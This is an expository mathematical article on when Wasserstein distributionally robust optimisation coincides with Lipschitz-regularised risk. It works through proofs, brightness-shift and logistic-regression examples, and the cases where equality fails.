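# Distributional robustness and Lipschitz regularisation: when they coincide and what that implies under distribution shift

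## Worst-case risk, Lipschitz constants and the inequality that links them

A statistical model is distributionally robust if it still works on data from a different distribution than its training data. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) seeks this property by choosing the model whose average loss is lowest under the worst distribution in some neighbourhood of the training data. Lipschitz regularisation instead keeps the training distribution and adds to the average loss a penalty on the loss function's Lipschitz constant, which is its steepest slope. The two methods solve the same problem under certain conditions, and an inequality connects them under almost no conditions. The idea of optimising against the worst distribution predates its use in machine learning. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) give the usual credit to Herbert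 Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand.

Suppose a clinic trains a classifier on images from one camera and then uses it on images from another. The new images are brighter or grainier, or show a slightly different mix of patients. The clinic has plenty of labelled images from the old camera and perhaps none from the new one, and it wants an upper bound on the average loss on the new images.

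### Risk, source and target

Let z be an example, consisting of an image x and its label y, and let ℓ(z) be a given model's loss on it. The risk R(P) is the expected loss under a distribution P, meaning the average of ℓ(z) when z follows P. The true distribution is unknown, so in practice one uses the empirical distribution, which puts equal weight on each training example. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the model with the lowest average loss on that sample. This lowest average is too optimistic an estimate of the model's risk, even if the camera never changes. The sample average is an unbiased estimate of the risk for any fixed model, but the minimum over many models is too low on average because the choice of model adapts to chance features of the sample. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) discusses this bias as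 the optimizer's curse, its name in decision analysis.

Changing the camera adds a different kind of error. The source distribution produced the training data, and the target distribution is the one on which the clinic uses the model. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that ERM offers no protection against a mismatch between the two. The mismatch is a covariate shift if only the distribution of the images changes, and a concept shift if the same image should now get a different label, for example because the clinic has adopted a new diagnostic rule.

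Concept shift, a change in how the label depends on the image, is not well defined for images of a kind that the old camera never produced, because the source has no labels for them. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, fix the definition by first pairing source images with target images, mostly near ones, and then comparing the label distributions within each pair.

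DRO replaces the single distribution P with an ambiguity set, or ball, of all distributions Q within a chosen distance r of P. The worst-case risk is the largest R(Q) over the ball, and DRO chooses the model that minimises it. If the ball contains the target distribution, the worst-case risk is the upper bound on target risk that the clinic was looking for. Which distributions the ball contains depends on how distance is defined.

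### Distances between distributions

In a simple example, each picture is a single number, its brightness. With the old camera, half of the pictures have brightness 1 and half have 2. With the new one, half have brightness 1 and half have 4. We can turn the old distribution P into the new distribution Q by leaving the mass at 1 in place and moving the mass at 2 to 4. Half of the mass then travels a distance of 2, so the average distance is 1. We could also move the mass at 1 to 4 and the mass at 2 to 1, for an average distance of (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Each such plan is a coupling, which is a joint distribution of pairs (Z, Z′) in which Z follows P and Z′ follows Q. The Wasserstein distance of type 1, W1(P, Q), is the lowest average distance that any coupling achieves, which is 1 in this example.

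The type-p distance Wp is the p-th root of the lowest average p-th power of the distance moved, taken over all couplings, which gives W2 = √2 ≈ 1.41 in the example. W∞ is the smallest value that a coupling can achieve for the longest single move, regardless of how much mass makes that move. In the example it is 2. By Jensen's inequality, Wp is never smaller than W1, so the Wp ball of radius r always lies inside the W1 ball of the same radius.

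The f-divergences instead measure difference using density ratios. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P, which is the average under Q of log(q(z)/p(z)), where q and p are the two densities (or, for discrete distributions, the probabilities). It is infinite if Q puts any probability where P has none. The KL divergence between the two cameras is therefore infinite, because the old one never recorded a brightness of 4. A KL ball around a training sample contains only reweightings of the training examples, so, as Kuhn and colleagues point out in their 2019 tutorial, rare disasters absent from the sample do not affect the worst case.

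The KL divergence also does not depend on how far apart the outcomes lie. If the new camera produces brightness 1 nine times in ten and brightness 2 otherwise, its KL divergence from the old one is about 0.37 and its W1 distance is 0.4. If brightness 2 is replaced by brightness 200 in both distributions, the KL divergence stays the same while W1 rises to 79.6.

People often use "divergence ball" loosely for a neighbourhood of either family, and this is a source of real confusion, because a theorem about W1 balls carries over to KL balls neither in its statement nor in its proof. (One measure belongs to both families. Total variation is an f-divergence, and it is also the cheapest transport cost if every move costs 1 whatever its length.)

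### The Lipschitz constant of the network and that of the loss

The Lipschitz constant Lip(f) of a function f is the largest value of |f(z) − f(z′)| / ‖z − z′‖ over all pairs of distinct points, which is the steepest slope between any two points on its graph. Its value depends on the norm ‖·‖ used to measure the change in z. For a linear function f(z) = w·z, Lip(f) is the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖∗, which is the largest value of w·v over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1. For example, if w = (3, 4) and the norm is Euclidean, the dual norm is also Euclidean and Lip(f) = 5. If the norm is the largest absolute coordinate, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute coordinates and Lip(f) = 7. If the norm is the sum of the absolute coordinates, the dual norm is the largest absolute coordinate and Lip(f) = 4. For a differentiable loss on the whole space, the Lipschitz constant is the largest dual norm of its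 gradient at any point. A Lipschitz constant therefore needs a stated norm, which must be the same as the one used in the Wasserstein distance.

In deep learning, "the Lipschitz constant" usually means that of the network h, which maps an image to a score or a probability. The inequality below uses the constant of the composed loss ℓ(y, h(x)) as a function of the example. If h has constant K and the loss has slope at most M in the network's output, the composed loss has constant at most K·M in the image. Chen and Xia work this out with separate constants for the image and the label. For binary cross-entropy with predicted probabilities between a and 1 − a, the slope is at most 1/a in the prediction and at most log((1 − a)/a) in the label. With a = 0.01, these bounds are 100 and about 4.6. If the network's output probability changes by at most 0.05 per unit of change in the image, the composed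 loss has constant at most 100 × 0.05 = 5 in the image.

The product of the Lipschitz constants can be a very loose bound. Suppose the network computes a score with constant K and passes it through a sigmoid, whose slope is at most 1/4, and then through a cross-entropy loss whose slope with respect to the predicted probability is at most 100. The product is K · 1/4 · 100 = 25K. But the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the score is the predicted probability minus the label, which is at most 1 in size, so the true constant is at most K. The product is loose because it multiplies the maximum slopes, even though the sigmoid is steepest at scores where the cross-entropy is fairly flat.

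### The inequality and its proof

Let P be any distribution under which the loss has a finite average, and let the loss have a finite Lipschitz constant. Then every distribution Q with W1(P, Q) ≤ r satisfies

R(Q) ≤ R(P) + r · Lip(ℓ).

For the proof, take a coupling (Z, Z′) of P and Q whose average distance is W1(P, Q), and write E for the average over its pairs:

R(Q) − R(P) = E[ℓ(Z′) − ℓ(Z)]

≤ Lip(ℓ) · E‖Z′ − Z‖

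= Lip(ℓ) · W1(P, Q) ≤ r · Lip(ℓ).

The first equality holds because Z follows P and Z′ follows Q. The second line follows from applying the definition of the Lipschitz constant to each pair, and the last line follows from the choice of coupling and then the size of the ball. The argument does not require a convex loss or any assumption about the model's architecture, the dimension of the data or the shape of P.

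In the brightness example, suppose a fixed model's loss is 0 up to brightness 1 and rises by 0.3 for each unit above that, whatever the label. With the old camera the losses are 0 and 0.3, so the average loss R(P) is 0.15. The Lipschitz constant is 0.3 and the distance between the cameras is 1, so the average loss with the new camera can be at most 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.45. The new camera's losses are 0 and 0.9, so their average is 0.45, equal to the bound.

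The bound holds for every Q in the ball, so the worst-case risk is at most R(P) + r·Lip(ℓ), the Lipschitz-penalised risk. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) states this upper bound for the W1 ball around a training sample and cites earlier work by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn. The 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues extends it to Wp balls for every p ≥ 1. The extension holds because these balls lie inside the W1 ball, though sharper penalties exist for them. The tutorial derives the bound from Kantorovich and Rubinstein's theorem that W1(P, Q) equals the largest difference in expected value, between P and Q, of any function with Lipschitz constant at most 1. The coupling argument needs only the easier half of that theorem, that no such difference exceeds W1(P, Q).

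The most recent work applies the inequality to a particular target distribution instead of a ball of distributions. Li and colleagues bound the excess loss of ERM on the target by a sampling term plus L·W1(source, target), where L is a Lipschitz constant of the loss. They also give an example in which the excess loss grows in proportion to the size of the shift, so no general bound can improve on the linear dependence.

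Chen and Xia split the right-hand side into two terms. For any coupling of source and target, the difference in risk is at most the Lipschitz constant in the image times the average distance the images move, plus the Lipschitz constant in the label times the average distance the labels move. With the cross-entropy figures above, an average movement of 0.1 in the images and a changed label in 5% of the pairs allow the loss to rise by up to 5 · 0.1 + 4.6 · 0.05 = 0.73. Smoothing the network lowers only the first term, so the 0.23 from the changed labels remains.

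In regression, the bound on target error depends on the true map from inputs to outputs as well as on the model, even if that map never changes. *Learning Where to Learn* (Guerra, Nelsen and Yang, 2025) takes the loss to be the distance between the model's output and the true map's output. As a function of the input, this loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most Lip(model) + Lip(true map), and the paper bounds the target error by the source error plus that sum times the W1 distance between the source and target input distributions. Training can reduce the model's constant but not the true map's, and a very smooth model of a steep map will have a large source error. Squared error has no finite Lipschitz constant on an unbounded space, so for that loss the paper uses W2 and a multiplier that grows with the second moments of the two distributions.

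### When the bound is attained, and whether it is small enough to matter

The right-hand side assumes that every move raises the loss at the steepest slope found anywhere, which may not be possible for any distribution in the ball. The new camera in the brightness example does reach the bound, because the loss rises at its full slope all the way from 2 to 4. If that loss is capped at 0.5, the Lipschitz constant is still 0.3 and the bound for a ball of radius 2 is 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.75, but no distribution can have an average loss above 0.5. The 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues reports that the bound is exact for logistic regression and many other linear predictors. However, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) cautions that an exact equivalence with regularisation does not hold in general, and that the worst case over a W1 ball depends heavily on the points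 where the loss attains its Lipschitz constant, which may be far from the data.

The other open question, which only measurement can settle, is whether the shifts that people meet in practice are small enough, in a norm for which trained networks are smooth enough, for the bound to be useful. Rough arithmetic is discouraging. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the new camera raises each of them by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, every image moves a Euclidean distance of 0.1 · √150,528 ≈ 38.8. The means of the two distributions differ by the same amount, so no coupling can give a smaller distance. Even if the composed loss has Lipschitz constant 1, the inequality allows the loss to rise by 38.8, whereas a classifier that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of only 6.9. Changing the norm may not help. If distance is the largest change in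 any value, it falls to 0.1, but the Lipschitz constant of the same loss can be up to 388 times as large. A smaller radius reduces the bound, but, as Li and colleagues point out, the target may then lie outside the ball, in which case the worst-case risk no longer covers it.

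## Proofs of equality: convex losses and the type-1 Wasserstein ball

For any loss, the worst-case risk over a W1 ball is at most the Lipschitz-penalised risk. If the loss is convex and the data may lie anywhere in space, the two are equal. Kuhn and colleagues state the theorem in their 2024 survey. Let P be any distribution on R^d with a finite mean, let ℓ be a convex and Lipschitz function of the example z, and let any norm measure distance. Then, for every radius r ≥ 0,

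sup { R(Q) : W1(P, Q) ≤ r } = R(P) + r · Lip(ℓ).

The supremum, written sup, is the smallest number that R(Q) never exceeds for Q in the ball. It replaces the maximum because the ball may contain no distribution that attains it.

Here, "convex" means convex in the data with the model held fixed, so the loss at the midpoint of two examples is at most the average of their losses. Logistic loss, the hinge loss of a linear support vector machine and the absolute error of a linear regression are all convex in this sense. This differs from convexity in the weights, which makes a model easy to train. A deep network's loss is in general convex in neither the data nor the weights. Squared error is convex in the data but has no finite Lipschitz constant on the whole space, so the theorem does not cover it.

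The equality holds for each model separately, so if every candidate model has a convex Lipschitz loss, DRO and Lipschitz-penalised training minimise the same function and yield the same model.

### The dual problem

The worst-case risk is a supremum over infinitely many distributions. Its dual is a minimum over a single number λ ≥ 0:

inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λr + E[ sup_z ( ℓ(z) − λ‖z − Z‖ ) ] }.

Here Z follows P, and z ranges over all of R^d. We can read λ as a penalty per unit of distance. Each example Z may move to any point z, where it contributes the loss ℓ(z) minus λ times the distance moved. The first term, λr, is the penalty for the full allowed distance r.

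The dual value is never below the worst-case risk. To see this, take any Q in the ball and a coupling (Z, Z′) of P and Q whose average distance is at most r. Since Z′ is one of the points z that the inner supremum considers, each pair satisfies

ℓ(Z′) ≤ sup_z ( ℓ(z) − λ‖z − Z‖ ) + λ‖Z′ − Z‖.

Averaging over the pairs gives weak duality: R(Q) ≤ E[sup_z (ℓ(z) − λ‖z − Z‖)] + λr for every λ. Strong duality, which says that the supremum of R(Q) over the ball equals the infimum of this bound over λ, is harder to prove. Kuhn and colleagues invoke it for a class of losses that includes all continuous ones.

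To solve the dual, write L for Lip(ℓ) and suppose first that λ ≥ L. The loss can rise by at most L per unit of distance, so

ℓ(z) − λ‖z − Z‖ ≤ ℓ(Z) + (L − λ)‖z − Z‖ ≤ ℓ(Z).

Moving never pays at this price. The choice z = Z attains the bound, so the inner supremum is exactly ℓ(Z).

Now suppose that λ < L. A convex function lies on or above each of its tangent planes, and at every point it equals the highest of them. If all these planes had slope at most s for some s < L, the function itself could never rise faster than s, and its Lipschitz constant would not be L. So there is a tangent plane, touching the loss at some point a, whose slope vector y has a dual norm s = ‖y‖∗ greater than λ. Let v be the unit vector along which that plane rises fastest, so that y·v = s. Starting from any example Z and moving a distance t in the direction v, we have

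ℓ(Z + tv) − λt ≥ ℓ(a) + y·(Z − a) + (s − λ)t.

The right-hand side grows without limit as t increases, so the inner supremum is infinite for every Z.

The dual objective is therefore infinite for λ < L and equal to λr + R(P) for λ ≥ L. Its minimum is R(P) + rL, attained at λ = L, and strong duality gives the theorem. In the brightness example of the previous section, where L = 0.3, R(P) = 0.15 and r = 1, the dual objective is 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 at λ = 0.4 and 0.45 at λ = 0.3. At λ = 0.2, each extra unit of brightness raises the loss by 0.1 more than the penalty, so the objective is infinite.

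The proof uses convexity only in the case λ < L. For a non-convex loss, the inner supremum may stay finite for some λ below L, and the minimum over λ may then be smaller than the Lipschitz-penalised risk.

### The distributions that approach the worst case

The tangent plane also shows which distributions bring the risk close to the bound. Keep a fraction 1 − q of the mass of P where it is, and move the remaining fraction q by a distance r/q in the direction v. The average distance moved is q · r/q = r, so the new distribution P_q lies in the ball for every q between 0 and 1. Its risk satisfies

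R(P_q) = (1 − q) R(P) + q E[ℓ(Z + (r/q)v)]

≥ (1 − q) R(P) + q E[ℓ(a) + y·(Z − a)] + rs.

As q tends to 0, the first term tends to R(P) and the second to 0, which leaves R(P) + rs. Since we can choose the tangent plane so that s is as close to L as we like, the worst-case risk is at least R(P) + rL. The inequality of the previous section shows that it is also at most R(P) + rL, so this construction proves the theorem without strong duality. Kuhn and colleagues prove it in essentially this way. In *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, Chu, Lin and Toh (2024) also avoid strong duality by constructing nearly worst-case distributions directly.

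Kuhn and colleagues point out that the supremum is usually not attained. If a loss keeps getting steeper as it approaches its limiting slope, moving mass further raises the loss slightly more per unit of distance, so the adversary (the imaginary opponent who picks Q) can always do better by moving less mass further. A loss with a linear section at the limiting slope, like the one in the brightness example, is an exception.

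In the limit, the adversary creates a few extreme outliers. It moves a vanishing share of the data a distance that grows without bound and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Logistic regression with weights (3, 4)

A logistic regression with weights w = (3, 4) and labels y = ±1 has the loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)) on an example with features x. The margin y w·x is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is between −1 and 0, and approaches −1 as the margin goes to minus infinity. The margin changes by at most ‖w‖∗ per unit of distance in x. Under Euclidean distance ‖w‖∗ = 5, so the loss has Lipschitz constant 5, and a ball of radius r = 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

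The label takes only two values, while the theorem assumes that examples fill the whole of R^d. Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in the preprint of *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, handle this by making it infinitely expensive to change a label. The adversary can then move only the features, and it is enough for the loss to be convex in x for each label separately. Logistic loss is equally steep for both labels, so the outliers can come from either class. (If the loss were steeper for one label, P would have to give that label some probability, because otherwise there would be no mass to move.)

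For example, let P consist of a single example at x = (0.4, 0.2) with label +1. Its margin is 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.2 = 2 and its loss is 0.127, so by the theorem the worst-case risk is 0.627. The loss rises fastest in the direction −w/5 = (−0.6, −0.8). The table shows the effect of moving a share q of the mass a distance 0.1/q in this direction.

| Share moved, q | Distance moved | New position | Loss there | Average loss |
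|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | (0.34, 0.12) | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| 0.1 | 1 | (−0.2, −0.6) | 3.05 | 0.419 |
| 0.01 | 10 | (−5.6, −7.8) | 48 | 0.606 |
| 0.001 | 100 | (−59.6, −79.8) | 498 | 0.625 |

All four distributions lie in the ball, and the average loss approaches 0.627 from below without reaching it. In a training sample of 1,000 examples, the last row corresponds to moving one example's features 100 units into the other class's region without changing its label.

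The first row is closer to what happens when a clinic changes its camera and every image shifts a little. Such a shift raises the loss by 0.074, and the penalty is nearly seven times as large. The penalty is exact for the whole ball but overstates the harm from this kind of shift. This is because the ball also contains distributions with a few absurd examples, which determine the supremum.

The penalty is also the same for every training set, because it depends only on the weights and the radius, not on where the data lie or how steep the loss is near them. This makes the penalised problem easy to solve, since it removes the search for the worst distribution. It also means that the penalty doesn't reflect which shifts are plausible for the data at hand.

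### Changing the distance changes the penalised norm

As the previous section showed, the dual norm of these weights is 7 if distance is the largest change in any one feature, and 4 if it is the sum of the changes. The penalty then becomes 0.7 or 0.4. If distance is the largest change, the outliers move equally in both features, in the direction (−1, −1). If it is the sum, they move only in the second feature, which has the larger weight.

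The lasso penalty, the sum of absolute weights, protects against a shift that can change every feature at once by the same amount. If the shift is measured by Euclidean distance instead, the penalty is the Euclidean norm of the weights. Ridge regression penalises the square of that norm, which the theorem does not directly produce.

The penalties 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 all correspond to a radius of 0.1, but the three balls differ in size. A move is never longer under the largest-change distance than under the Euclidean distance, and never longer under the Euclidean distance than under the sum. The ball for the largest-change distance therefore contains the other two, and it has the largest penalty. So comparing radii across distances can be misleading.

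The distance can also treat features differently. If a change in the first feature counts double inside the Euclidean distance, the dual norm becomes √((3/2)² + 4²) ≈ 4.27 and the penalty falls to 0.427. If the second feature cannot change at all, for example because it records a patient's year of birth, only the first weight counts and the penalty is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Fixing the labels rules out label changes in the same way. A modeller who knows which measurements will be unreliable on the target can therefore choose the distance to reflect this, and by the theorem that choice determines the penalty on the corresponding weights.

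### How the result developed

The link between regularisation and robustness predates the Wasserstein version. Kuhn and colleagues list a 2009 paper on support vector machines by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor among those that explain familiar regularisers as protection against perturbed data. For a linear support vector machine, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y w·x) has Lipschitz constant ‖w‖∗ in the features, so the theorem again gives a penalty on the norm of the weights.

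Kuhn and colleagues credit a 2018 paper by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn with connecting Wasserstein balls to Lipschitz regularisation. They also cite 2015 and 2019 papers by Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn that used the connection to interpret common regularisers probabilistically. The 2019 paper proved equality for linear classifiers whose loss is a convex Lipschitz function of the margin, with a ball around the training sample.

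Chu and colleagues compare the conditions used in this literature and distinguish two kinds of result. The first equates the worst-case risk with its dual, a minimisation over λ with a supremum inside it. The second equates the worst-case risk with a penalised risk, which is much easier to compute but requires stronger assumptions. They place Gao and Kleywegt's 2023 paper, which establishes the dual for a very broad class of losses, in the first group. They place Blanchet, Kang and Murthy's 2019 paper in the second, with exact penalties for logistic loss and, using a W2 ball, for the squared error of a linear regression. The losses of deep networks usually satisfy the conditions for the dual but lack the convexity that would let us solve it by hand.

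In the published version of their paper, Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2021) extended the equality to balls centred on any probability distribution, whereas earlier theorems mostly used the training sample as the centre. They also extended it from R^d to any separable Banach space, a class that includes many infinite-dimensional function spaces. Their proof starts from the dual and replaces the loss with its convex envelope, the largest convex function that never exceeds it. A convex loss is its own envelope, so the replacement changes nothing and equality follows. For other losses, the same argument bounds the gap.

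Their theorem also covers any closed convex cost c(x − y) that is positively homogeneous of degree k ≥ 1, meaning that c(ax) = a^k c(x) for every a > 0. Examples are a norm (k = 1) and a squared norm (k = 2). The preprint had covered only k = 1. With such a cost, the ball contains every distribution reachable from P at an average cost of at most r, and the Lipschitz constant of f becomes the smallest λ for which |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ λ c(x − y) for all x and y.

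For a finite cost of degree greater than 1, this extension has no real content. Suppose that f has a finite constant λ, and divide the segment from x to y into n equal steps. Each step costs c(x − y)/n^k, so f changes by at most λ c(x − y)/n^k over it. Adding up the n steps gives

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ λ c(x − y) / n^(k−1).

This holds for every n, and for k > 1 the right-hand side tends to 0 as n grows, so f(x) = f(y) for all x and y. With squared distance, for example, the total transport cost of ten equal steps is a tenth that of one long step, and the total for a hundred steps is a hundredth. Only constant functions therefore have a finite Lipschitz constant, and for a constant loss the worst-case risk trivially equals the ordinary risk. If the transport cost is infinite in some directions, f may vary along them, but no mass can move that way, so the equality remains trivial. Useful penalties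 for squared distance exist, but they take a different form.

Degree 1 also needs care if the cost depends on direction. Suppose examples lie on a line, moving right costs 2 per unit, moving left costs 1, and the loss is f(z) = z. A budget of r allows a shift of r/2 to the right, so the worst-case risk exceeds R(P) by r/2. The definition with the absolute value also counts the fall in loss from a leftward move, which is 1 per unit of cost, so it gives a constant of 1 and a penalty of r. Equality holds if the constant is instead the largest rise in loss per unit of cost of the move that produces it. The two definitions agree for norms, which assign the same cost to both directions.

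### A growth condition in place of convexity

The outlier construction uses only one consequence of convexity, that the loss keeps rising at nearly its full slope far from the data. Huang, Li and Mao (2026), in *When Wasserstein DRO Reduces Exactly*, make this property the assumption. A Lipschitz loss meets their growth condition if there are a point x0 and a unit vector v such that

limsup as m → ∞ of [ℓ(x0 + mv) − ℓ(x0)] / m = Lip(ℓ).

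The fraction is the average slope of the loss over the first m units of a ray from x0, and the limsup is the largest value that this average keeps coming close to as m grows. Huang and colleagues state the condition with a sequence of directions, which is equivalent in R^d because every sequence of unit vectors there has a convergent subsequence.

The condition has a simple picture on a graph of the loss against distance along the ray. The graph never rises above the straight line that leaves its starting point with slope Lip(ℓ). The condition holds if the chord from the starting point to the point on the graph at distance m has a slope that approaches Lip(ℓ) as m grows.

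For logistic loss, the graph may be nearly flat at first, but it later runs almost parallel to the line at a fixed distance below it, so the chord's slope approaches the line's. If the loss is bounded above, the chord's slope falls towards zero. If the loss is steep only on a short stretch near the data and gentler beyond it, the steep stretch sets the line's slope, and the chord's slope settles at a lower value.

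The graph may go flat for a while and fall well below the line, as long as it later climbs at full slope for long enough to bring the chord back up, and keeps doing so at ever greater distances.

The proof that the condition is sufficient reuses the outliers. Let L = Lip(ℓ), and choose a large distance m at which the average slope from x0 is at least L − δ for some small δ. An example at another point x can make the same move mv. The loss at the start and the loss at the end each differ from their counterparts on the ray by at most L‖x − x0‖, so

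ℓ(x + mv) − ℓ(x) ≥ m(L − δ) − 2L‖x − x0‖.

If we move a fraction r/m of the mass by mv, the average distance moved is r, and the risk rises by at least r(L − δ) − (r/m) · 2L · E‖Z − x0‖. The second term vanishes as m grows, and δ can be as small as we like, so the worst-case risk equals R(P) + rL. The argument works for every P with a finite mean and every r. A convex Lipschitz loss always meets the condition, because it lies above its steepest tangent planes and their slopes bound the chord's slope from below. The theorem for convex losses is therefore a special case.

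Huang and colleagues give several non-convex losses that qualify. One of them depends only on the norm of z:

ℓ(z) = τ(‖z‖ − c) if ‖z‖ > c, and ℓ(z) = (1 − τ)(c − ‖z‖) otherwise.

With τ = 0.8 and c = 2, the loss is 0.4 at the origin, falls with slope 0.2 to zero at distance 2, and rises with slope 0.8 beyond that. Its graph along a line through the origin is W-shaped, and the middle peak between the two zeros makes the loss non-convex. The Lipschitz constant is 0.8, and every ray from the origin meets the growth condition.

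Let P put all its mass at the origin, and let r = 0.5. The theorem gives a worst-case risk of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. Yet any short move lowers the loss, because the origin is a local peak, and moving all the mass by 0.5 reduces the risk to 0.3. To raise the risk, the adversary has to move mass past the dip. If it moves 1% of the mass a distance of 50, the loss there is 0.8 × 48 = 38.4, and the average is 0.99 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 38.4 = 0.78. So the equality can hold even if the loss falls as mass moves away from the data and the penalty is set by the slope farther out, where the loss rises.

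The theorem also covers risk measures other than the average, such as the commonly used conditional value-at-risk at level α, which is the average of the worst 1 − α share of the losses. Huang and colleagues show that under the growth condition its worst case over the ball is its value under P plus r · Lip(ℓ)/(1 − α). Kuhn and colleagues had proved a corresponding formula for convex losses. For the average of the worst tenth (α = 0.9), the logistic penalty rises from 0.5 to 5, because the outliers all fall in that tenth, where their share is ten times their share of all the losses.

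Chu and colleagues list an earlier sufficient condition of this kind, a 2022 result by Gao and colleagues that obtains equality for Lipschitz losses under "tightness at infinity". Huang and colleagues add that if the loss coincides with a convex function outside some bounded set, the growth condition is also necessary for the equality to hold for every reference distribution and every radius. The W-shaped loss coincides with a convex function in this way, since it departs from convexity only within distance 2 of the origin.

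The proof of the converse is short. Suppose that the growth condition fails for such a loss. Because the loss is convex far out, its average slope along each ray settles to a limit, and all of these limits lie below L by some fixed amount. Hence there are constants B and δ > 0 such that

ℓ(x0 + tv) ≤ ℓ(x0) + B + (L − δ)t

for every direction v and every distance t. The constant B allows for any steep stretches near x0. Now let P put all its mass at x0. Every Q in the ball of radius r has an average distance of at most r from x0, so its risk is at most ℓ(x0) + B + (L − δ)r. Once r exceeds B/δ, this is less than ℓ(x0) + Lr, and equality fails. The steep stretches can raise the loss by only a limited amount, whereas the penalty grows in proportion to the radius.

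The converse concerns all distributions and radii together, so equality can still hold for a particular P and a small r when the growth condition fails. The brightness loss capped at 0.5 violates the condition, but for a ball of radius 0.2 around the old camera's distribution, the bound is 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.21, and moving the images at brightness 2 to 2.4 reaches it exactly. This works because the loss is steepest where the data lie, and the move uses up the radius before the loss reaches its cap.

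## Where equality fails: bounded inputs, non-convex losses and changed labels

In the proofs of equality, the adversary moves a vanishing share of the data ever further away, in a direction along which the loss keeps rising at its steepest slope. If the inputs are bounded or the loss levels off, the adversary cannot always do this, and the worst-case risk may be lower than the Lipschitz-penalised risk. The gap between the two risks depends on the loss, the radius and where the data lie.

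### Bounded inputs

When inputs are bounded, equality can fail even if the loss is linear and therefore convex. One example has the loss f(x) = x, inputs restricted to between 0 and 1, all the data at 0.9, and r = 0.3. The slope is 1, so the penalised risk is 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. The adversary's best move is to shift all the mass to 1, which uses only 0.1 of the radius and gives a risk of 1.0. The penalised risk therefore exceeds the worst-case risk by 0.2.

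The proof fails in the dual problem, where λ is the penalty per unit of distance. For every λ < 1, the inner supremum is infinite on the whole line, but on [0, 1] it is 1 − 0.1λ, reached by moving from 0.9 to 1. The dual objective for λ < 1 is therefore 0.3λ + 1 − 0.1λ = 1 + 0.2λ, and its minimum is 1.0 at λ = 0. For this loss, equality holds up to a radius of 0.1, the distance from the data to the edge of the interval.

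Pixel values have limits of this kind, and with a curved loss the limits matter even at small radii. The logistic regression of the previous section, with weights (3, 4) and one positive example at (0.4, 0.2), had a worst-case risk of 0.627 at r = 0.1. Now suppose that both features must lie between 0 and 1. This rules out the outliers that pushed the risk towards 0.627, which sat at points such as (−5.6, −7.8). The highest possible loss for a positive example is now 0.693, at the corner (0, 0). The adversary's best plan moves about 22% of the mass to that corner, a distance of 0.447, and raises the average loss from 0.127 to only 0.254. On the unit square, the loss for the positive label has slope at most 2.5. Using this as the Lipschitz constant gives a penalised risk of 0.127 + 0.25 = 0.377, which is still well above the worst case.

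The effect of pixel limits on the adversary depends on how distance is measured. Images with 150,528 values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube with a Euclidean diagonal of 388, so a single outlier can still move a long way. If distance is the largest change in any one value, no image can move further than 1. An adversary with radius 0.1 must then move at least a tenth of the data to use its full radius, so it cannot rely on a handful of extreme outliers.

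### A loss that levels off

Write relu(t) for max(0, t), and let the loss be the output of a network with two hidden units:

f(x) = relu(10(x − 1)) − relu(10(x − 1) − 1).

Consider a loss f that is 0 up to x = 1, rises with slope 10 to the value 1 at x = 1.1, and stays there. Put all the data at 0 and let the radius be r = 0.11. The radius limits the mass moved times the distance, so a tenth of the mass can move to 1.1, which raises the risk from 0 to 0.1. No plan can raise it further, because f(x) is never more than |x|/1.1. The penalty is 10 × 0.11 = 1.1, so the penalised risk is also 1.1. That is 1.0 above the worst-case risk and exceeds the loss's maximum value of 1.

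If the data lie at 1 instead, at the foot of the slope, moving all the mass by 0.05 raises the loss by 0.5, which equals the penalty at r = 0.05. So the gap for the same network and radius can be zero or large, depending on the data.

ReLU networks can easily fail the growth condition of the previous section, which requires the steepest slope to persist along directions running to infinity. A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions. Every ray eventually enters one region and stays there, so the network's average slope along the ray tends to its slope in that region. If the network is steepest only in bounded regions, no ray can stay in them and the condition fails. Even an unbounded steep region may not be enough. If we give the two-unit network a second input that it ignores, the steep region becomes an infinitely long strip only 0.1 wide, and the loss rises only across the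 strip's width.

### Measuring the slope from the data

The global Lipschitz constant counts a steep stretch even if the data are far from it. Chu and colleagues use a smaller constant, the least L such that

|ℓ(z′) − ℓ(z)| ≤ L · d(z′, z)

for every training example z and every possible point z′, where d is the distance. They prove that R(P) + rL is still an upper bound on the worst-case risk over a W1 ball. It is exact if, from each training example, the adversary can find points at least r away at which the average rise per unit of distance is as close to L as desired.

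For the two-unit network with data at 0, the steepest line from the data point to the graph meets the graph at x = 1.1, so its slope is L = 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909. With r = 0.11, the formula gives 0.1, which is the true worst case. For f(x) = x on [0, 1] with data at 0.9, L is 1, but the interval contains no point 0.3 above 0.9, so the condition for equality fails at radius 0.3.

Chu and colleagues give an example with the hard sigmoid, max{0, min{1, (t + 1)/2}}, which is also a difference of two ReLUs, applied to a linear score t. If the weights have dual norm 1, the global constant is 1/2. When all the data have score 0, L is also 1/2 and equality holds up to r = 1. When they all have score −3, the score must increase by 4 for the loss to rise from 0 to 1, so L is 1/4 and equality holds up to r = 4. Equality fails beyond these radii because the loss cannot exceed 1.

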